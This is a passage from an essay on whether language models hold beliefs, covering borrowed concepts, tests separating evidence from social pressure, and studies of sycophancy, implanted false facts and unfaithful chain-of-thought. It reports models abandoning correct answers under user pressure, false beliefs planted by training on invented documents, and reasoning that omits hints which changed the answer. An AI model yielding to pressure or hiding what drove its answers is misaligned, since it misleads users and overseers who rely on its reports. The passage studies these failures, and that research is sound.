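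Harman's account also needs an expert, but Mark Greenberg has described communities where nobody fully masters a concept and several people each understand part of it. "Red" may be an example, since painters, physicists and people with ordinary eyesight know different things about it, and none of them is the expert to whom all the others defer. Speaks concludes that content can belong to the public language without having come from any one speaker's mind.

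Even so, speakers cannot all borrow a word's content from one another. If every speaker who uses "red" did so because others did, and none of them had ever responded to a red thing, the word would be in the same position as Grindrod's invented language. Somebody has to connect the word with the colour, and billions of people do, so language models easily meet this requirement. A further claim is that each borrower must have some concepts of their own. The usual examples do not test this claim, because Bob and Burge's patient have eyes and hands and many concepts that they use every day without relying on anyone.

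One argument for the further claim is that a thinker who had borrowed all its content would have thoughts only about words. On this view, the assistant could believe that the rash has the colour people call "red", but not that the rash is red. Speaks gives a reason to reject the general principle behind this argument, that borrowing a word turns every thought that uses it into a thought about the word. Brian Loar had suggested that "gold" means something like "the kind that our experts call 'gold'". Speaks replies that people can believe that a ring is gold without having any beliefs about experts.

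A better argument starts from Green's Swahili. Green also borrowed his words, but he has no belief about dogs, so a thinker has to do more than produce the words. Bob does more, because he infers that the United States had at least thirteen presidents before Pierce and that one of its presidents played baseball. These inferences need concepts such as AND and MORE THAN. It is hard to see how anyone could get those purely by deferring, because deferring to someone about what follows from a sentence already involves drawing conclusions from what they say. So a thinker probably does need some concepts of its own, but logical and numerical ones might be enough, and those are the ones for which inference alone is most likely to suffice. If so, even a text-only assistant could borrow the concept RED.

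Borrowing would also matter for a multimodal assistant. Suppose it consistently labels dark red rashes "brown". If its own labelling fixed the content of its concept RED, that concept would cover only the brighter shades, and the assistant would be right every time. If it has borrowed the concept from human speakers, it is wrong about those rashes.

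## Whether language models change their claims for good reasons

When a dermatologist corrects an assistant for calling dark red rashes "brown", the assistant's response is evidence about whether it has beliefs at all. If belief requires a capacity to update rationally on evidence, as Flores holds, then giving way to every objection casts as much doubt on whether the assistant has beliefs as never giving way.

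It is hard to tell why an assistant has changed its answer, because evidence and pressure usually arrive together. For example, a patient who mentions that the only lamp in the room was red probably also wants the assistant to take back what it wrote.

### Separating evidence from pressure

We can separate the two by keeping the claim fixed and varying each influence separately. Suppose the assistant has processed a photograph of a patient's arm and written "the rash is red". An insurance clerk who has the patient's notes but has never seen the arm then joins the conversation. We make four copies of the conversation, and the clerk sends a different message in each.

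| | No pressure | Pressure to withdraw |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing relevant | "The lamp in the room was new." The assistant should keep its claim. | "The lamp in the room was new. My manager will be furious unless you say the rash isn't red." It should keep its claim. |
| Evidence against the claim | "The only lamp in the room was red." It should withdraw the claim or become less sure. | "The only lamp in the room was red. My manager will be furious unless you say the rash isn't red." It should respond as it would without the pressure. |

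The messages come from a clerk rather than the patient because a patient can see her own arm, so her saying that the rash isn't red would be some evidence that it isn't. The manager's temper is no evidence about the arm. *BASIL* (2025) treats a user's stated belief as evidence, much as the patient's statement would be, and compares how much a model changes its view when the user holds the belief with how much it does when a third party holds it.

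An assistant that withdraws its claim only in the bottom row is responding to the evidence, and one that withdraws only in the right-hand column is responding to pressure. If it withdraws everywhere except the top left, it may be sensitive to both or may withdraw after any objection, and we cannot tell which from these four messages. Never withdrawing suggests rigidity, unless the assistant had already allowed for the light. If it withdraws even in the top left, its answer was never stable. If it withdraws when the message mentions only the lamp, but not when the message mentions both the lamp and the manager, the pressure has made it less willing to withdraw.

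In practice we would repeat the test and compare rates. Suppose the assistant withdraws 5% of the time with neither influence, 70% with evidence alone, 40% with pressure alone and 85% with both. We can average the difference that each influence makes with and without the other:

effect of evidence = ½[(70 − 5) + (85 − 40)] = 55 points

effect of pressure = ½[(40 − 5) + (85 − 70)] = 25 points

The test also needs many kinds of evidence, to rule out a program that only reacts to a list of phrases.

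### What changes a model's answer

Guo and Cui (2026), in *BeliefScope*, ran an experiment of this form with 36 scenarios from 12 fields, on questions such as whether a patient should receive antibiotics. They asked two small models, Qwen3-8B and Llama 3.1-8B, to give a probability, to choose between opposing the claim, supporting it and being uncertain, and to recommend an action. For choices and actions, they scored each effect from −1 to 1, with positive scores for movement towards the conclusion that the evidence or pressure favoured.

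| Model | Evidence on choice | Pressure on choice | Evidence on action | Pressure on action |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 0.35 | 0.12 | −0.04 | 0.18 |
| Llama 3.1-8B | 0.20 | 0.02 | 0.07 | −0.02 |

Both models' choices followed the evidence more than the pressure. But Qwen's recommended actions followed the pressure and hardly moved with the evidence, which is a problem for anyone who thinks one belief underlies both its choices and its recommendations. When Guo and Cui asked Llama the same question three times, it made the same choice every time in only 48.6% of cases, so it often had no settled claim to revise.

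A narrower kind of revision occurs when a new premise defeats a conclusion. From "the skin looks red in the photograph", we may conclude that the rash is red. When we learn about the lamp, the premise remains true but no longer supports the conclusion. Adding premises to a valid deductive argument cannot make it invalid, so a model could be excellent at deduction and still be bad at giving up conclusions. Guo and Cui mention two sets of test questions for this kind of revision, Belief-R and DEFREASING, and say that models update imperfectly on such tests.

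Shapira, Cheng and Orgad (2026), in *Is Sycophancy a Form of In-Context Updating?*, tested GPT-5.6 Terra, GPT-5.6 Luna, Claude Opus 5 and Claude Sonnet 5. They took multiple-choice questions that a model had answered correctly and added a claim that a particular wrong option was right, so the claim conflicted with what the model had learned in training. They then varied the source of the claim while keeping the claim the same. The models followed the user's opinion somewhat more often than a neutral third party's, but they followed apparently credible sources, such as experts and lookup tools, much more often than they followed the user. They also followed a source more often when the prompt gave it a better track record. When the user and a more trustworthy source backed different wrong options, models that changed their answer chose the source's option more often than the user's.

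Adopting a wrong answer can be rational in these cases. Suppose a question has ten options, and a model is 90% confident in its own answer and gives 5% to the option that a source names. If the source is right 90% of the time and spreads its mistakes evenly over the other nine options, it is 0.9 / (0.1/9) = 81 times as likely to name that option when the option is right as when the model's own answer is right. The odds of the source's option against the model's own then rise from 1:18 to 81:18, so the model should switch. If the source were right only half the time, the odds would be 9:18, and the model should keep its answer. Shapira and colleagues therefore judge a revision by the support available when the model makes it, whether or not the new answer is true.

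In a further test, half of the questions were ones the model had got wrong, and the claim supported the correct answer. Opus 5 adopted the user's suggestion 21% of the time, and Sonnet 5 78%. For the more credible sources, the figures were 27% and 98%. Opus 5 looks much better than Sonnet 5 if we count only how often each gives way to users, but a more credible source raised its rate by only 6 points, compared with 20 for Sonnet 5.

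Researchers call excessive agreement with users sycophancy, and these numbers show why a low rate of it can mislead. Basta, Haghighi and colleagues (2026), in *Correction or Manipulation?*, tried to separate good judgment about objections from mere reluctance to give way. They asked seven models questions that each answered consistently, and then had simulated users challenge the right and the wrong answers in the same ways. If H is the proportion of wrong answers that a model gives up for the right one, and F the proportion of right answers that it gives up for a wrong one, then

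discrimination = z(H) − z(F)

reluctance = −½[z(H) + z(F)].

Here z converts a proportion into a position on a bell curve, measured in standard deviations from the middle. A model that gives up 90% of its wrong answers and 40% of its right ones has a discrimination score of 1.53. A model that gives up 20% of its wrong answers and 10% of its right ones looks less sycophantic, but its score is 0.44.

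Only the two GPT-6 models in the study discriminated well. Citing a source the model could not check made five of the seven models more likely to give way and four worse at discriminating, while stronger wording made little difference. Basta and colleagues also had the models act as customer-support agents that could change an account only for verified users. Five never broke this rule, including some that had readily abandoned correct answers. Pressure apparently changed what those models wrote, but they still followed the rule when they acted.

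Smaller models may change a claim just because they are given another answer, rather than because of an argument. *Not One Belief* (Tran, 2026) tested the effect of telling a model that it is wrong separately from that of giving it another answer. Asking again or agreeing with the model fixed almost no errors, and objecting without offering an alternative made answers unstable but no better. Supplying an answer had a large effect whether it was right or wrong. Of 81 trivia errors that Qwen2.5-7B repeated when asked again, supplying the correct answer fixed 75% to 95%, depending on the wording. Giving models one retrieved sentence instead fixed 67% to 76% of such errors if the sentence contained the answer and at most 12% if it did not.

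A sentence that contains the answer is usually better evidence, so the last result alone doesn't show that the models copied blindly. But the models also gave up many correct answers when the user suggested plausible wrong ones. Testing sentences that mention the right answer only to deny it would help, since a model that responds to evidence should treat these differently from sentences that assert it.

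### How deeply a model believes an implanted fact

Researchers can also change what a model learned in training and then argue with the model. In *Believe It or Not*, Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025) implanted 24 false claims in Llama 3.3 70B, usually one at a time. Some were plausible, such as one about a golfer's career, and others were absurd, such as the claim that gravity weakens with the cube of distance. They compared three methods: a persuasive prompt, a direct edit to the weights, and training on about 40,000 invented documents that present the claim as true.

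The researchers measured the depth of belief in three ways. The first is generality, which is whether the model uses the claim in tasks that don't mention it. For example, a model that believes cakes bake at 450°F, when the usual temperature is 350°F, should use the higher figure in code for a smart oven and take it into account when estimating how much bakeries spend on oven maintenance. The second is robustness, which they tested by telling the model that its training had included something false, asking it to find the errors in a text that assumed the claim, and having another model argue against the claim for four turns. The third is whether the model's activations for the claim resemble those for true statements, which they checked with probes.

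The model used claims widely when they came from prompts or invented documents, but not when they came from direct edits. When challenged, it often abandoned the prompted claims but kept most of those from documents. In a separate test with Qwen3-32B, longer reasoning made little difference to the claims from documents. Absurd claims held up less well. A model trained on the false law of gravity used it to solve physics problems, but could identify it as a mistake when asked to criticise a text. Similarly, on a strict test, the probes could tell most implanted falsehoods from truths, but not the most plausible ones from documents.

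Generality is a good sign of belief on almost any theory, but robustness is a less clear one. The opponent in these debates was right and often had good arguments, so a model scored higher by resisting evidence. Helton's Sheryl, whose brain lesion leaves her unable to give up her opinion about the farmers' market, would get a perfect score. Still, the model had in effect read 40,000 documents that agreed with each other, and it may be reasonable not to abandon what they say after one argument. Researchers could test this by varying the quality of the argument. A belief in Flores's sense may be hard to change, but strong evidence should change it more often than insistence does.

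Sutradhar and Roger (2026), in *Can you make models believe false facts in the prompt?*, tried to make a model hold claims from its prompt as deeply as claims it was trained on. They trained Qwen3-8B on documents about thousands of invented facts, with each document preceded by a tag stating its fact, and then put a new false fact in the tag. On simple questions, the model went along with the new fact without citing the prompt 9% of the time before training and 86% after training on 10,000 facts. But its claims were easier to overturn in conversation than those of models trained on a single fact.

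Before the extra training, the model often relied on the tagged fact but wrote that it came from the prompt. Sutradhar and Roger count this as a failure because they want the model to treat the fact as its own knowledge. But attributing the fact to the prompt seems to be a better response to reasons, since a thinker who remembers where a claim came from can drop it on learning that the source is unreliable.

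### The reason a model gives

When the assistant withdraws "the rash is red", it may write that a red lamp makes the photograph unreliable. That is a good reason to withdraw the claim, but the assistant might have done so because of the clerk's manager and mentioned the lamp only because that reason sounds better.

To test whether a model's written reasoning reveals what influenced its answer, researchers ask it a multiple-choice question, then ask again with a hint that points to another option. The hint might be a user's opinion or an answer hidden in the question's metadata. If the model switches to that option, they check whether its reasoning mentions the hint.

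In a 2025 Anthropic study of this kind, Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned hints that had changed its answer only 25% of the time, and DeepSeek-R1 39% of the time, as Young (2026) reports in *Lie to Me*. *From Decorative to Load-Bearing* (2026) gives a figure under 20% for reasoning models trained by reinforcement learning. Young tested 12 open-weight models on 498 questions and found that their overall rates of mentioning such hints ranged from 39.7% to 89.9%. When the hint was a user's opinion, the average was 53.9%. A keyword count suggested that models mentioned the hint in about 87.5% of their reasoning but in only 28.6% of their final answers, so someone who reads only the answer would usually miss it. The exact rates are uncertain, because three ways of classifying the same responses gave overall results up to 12.9 percentage points apart.

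Zaman and Srivastava (2025), in *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?*, object that leaving something out is different from misrepresenting it, and that no short text could describe everything that affects an answer. They sampled many responses to each question and estimated the chance that at least one of *k* responses would mention the hint. When the hint was a professor's opinion and *k* was 16, the chance was nearly 0.9 for one small model but under 0.5 for the other two. When the hint was in metadata, sampling more responses hardly raised the chance.

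The high figure is less reassuring than it looks. If a model mentioned the hint in only 13% of its responses, the chance that at least one of 16 would mention it would still be

1 − 0.87¹⁶ ≈ 0.89.

The patient gets only one response rather than sixteen. Zaman and Srivastava's stronger argument is that a hint can influence the answer through the written reasoning without being mentioned there. For example, a professor's opinion might lead a model to consider only the points in favour of the professor's option. The reasoning would then help produce the answer without showing why the model considered only those points. *Thought Branches* (2025) describes a way to look for this by regenerating the reasoning from different points to see where the hint takes effect.

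Training can also make stated reasons less reliable. When Sutradhar and Roger went on to reward their model for using the tagged fact without mentioning the tag, it cited the prompt less often. They warn that this makes their measure of belief harder to trust. Young reports that in the Anthropic study, models that learned to exploit hints during training mentioned them less than 2% of the time.

None of this shows that models can't respond to evidence. The ability to do so need not work consciously, and people are often wrong about what changed their minds. But we can't establish that a model has this ability by asking the assistant why it withdrew its claim. The four copies of the conversation are better evidence, because they show which message led to the withdrawal, regardless of how the assistant explains it.

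### Three explanations of failure

If the assistant withdraws its claim because of the manager's temper, one explanation is that it has no capacity to respond to evidence. It may then be what Hofweber and colleagues call arational, meaning that norms of rationality don't apply to it, just as they don't apply to a toaster. Another explanation is that it has the capacity, but training to please people masks it, which would make the assistant irrational. A third is that it can respond to evidence only within a conversation, while what it learned in training stays the same.

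If the capacity did not exist, the quality of evidence should make no difference. Tran's results come closest to this, since small models accepted right and wrong answers alike. But the lack of a capacity does not explain well why larger models followed sources more often as their stated accuracy rose. A list of trusted phrases could explain why "expert" carries more weight than "user", but only a strange list would produce a graded response to percentages. These experiments mostly concern the credibility of sources, so we learn less from them about evidence like the lamp, which the assistant has to connect with the claim by itself.

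The second explanation has some support because engineers train assistants using people's ratings, and people tend to give higher ratings to responses that agree with them. If a tendency to please users were masking the capacity, models should do better when the user will not see the answer. Shapira and colleagues told models that their answer would be scored only on accuracy, and that either the user or only an independent grader would see it. The user's false belief had about the same effect in both cases. This is evidence against the idea that models know better and are flattering the reader, but it does not rule out that training has made agreement automatic.

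Shapira and colleagues also looked for the mask inside two small models. They found 1,000 weights, out of billions, that supported giving way to users, and set them to zero. The models then gave way less often and kept most of their other abilities, but they also became less willing to accept corrections from reliable sources when their own answer was wrong. Removing a mask should leave the underlying capacity intact, so this looks more like damage to the capacity itself. When the researchers selected weights again using only examples of reliable sources, about a third matched the original set. Repeating the original selection with new examples gave an overlap of 70% to 85%, so the mechanisms for giving way to users and for accepting reliable corrections are probably connected but not identical.

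A mask would explain one result well. Guo and Cui instructed models to update on evidence and ignore pressure. Gemma3-12B then responded much more to evidence under pressure, by 0.56 on their scale for choices. The results for Qwen and Llama were too uncertain to show an improvement. A similar instruction in the study by Basta and colleagues mostly changed how readily models gave way, and improved discrimination in only one of the seven models.

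I think the best explanation for the larger models is the one Shapira and colleagues favour. On this view, the models have a general capacity to use claims in a conversation, but they use it badly by giving users' unsupported claims too much weight, as people do when they believe a confident stranger. If this is right, engineers can't assume that a less sycophantic assistant is more responsive to reasons.

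The third explanation is partly true by design, because nothing a patient writes changes the model's weights during a conversation. A new chat repaired none of Tran's 81 persistent errors. Tran did not test whether a correction in one chat helps in the next, but it cannot unless a memory carries text between them. The difference that Slocum and colleagues found between prompted and trained claims also fits this explanation. However, their prompted claims were false, and a thinker with accurate stored information should give them up when another model argues well against them.

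### Is it enough to revise within one conversation?

Any belief the assistant has about the patient's rash comes from this conversation, and there is nothing to revise in any other, so revising the belief here seems to be enough.

Claims stored in a model's weights are a harder case. Suppose a model learned in training that a certain cream is safe, and a doctor shows it a recall notice. The model withdraws the claim, but in a new conversation it recommends the cream to the next patient. If the model itself is the believer, it seems not to have updated its belief. On Helton's view, a believer must be able to revise its beliefs using mechanisms it already has, and a model in use has no mechanism for changing its weights.

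But a person who can no longer form lasting memories is in a similar position. If her doctor showed her the recall notice, she would agree at once that the cream isn't safe, but an hour later she would recommend it again. We would still say that she believes it is safe, and that she responded rationally to the notice and then forgot. So a capacity to respond to evidence can't require every revision to last.

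A revision does have to persist and affect the assistant's later answers if it is to function even partly as a belief. If the assistant withdraws "the rash is red", it should no longer treat redness as settled when it suggests a diagnosis ten messages later. Researchers could test this by adapting the generality tests of Slocum and colleagues and asking which cream the patient needs without mentioning colour. If the assistant still recommends treatment for a red rash, it has withdrawn only the sentence. If its advice changes because of the lamp but not because of the manager, it meets Flores's condition for this claim, as far as we can currently test. Meeting that condition is necessary for belief but not sufficient. A forecasting program that revises the chance of rain with every new barometer reading might also meet it, and many people would hesitate to say that the program believes it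 will rain.
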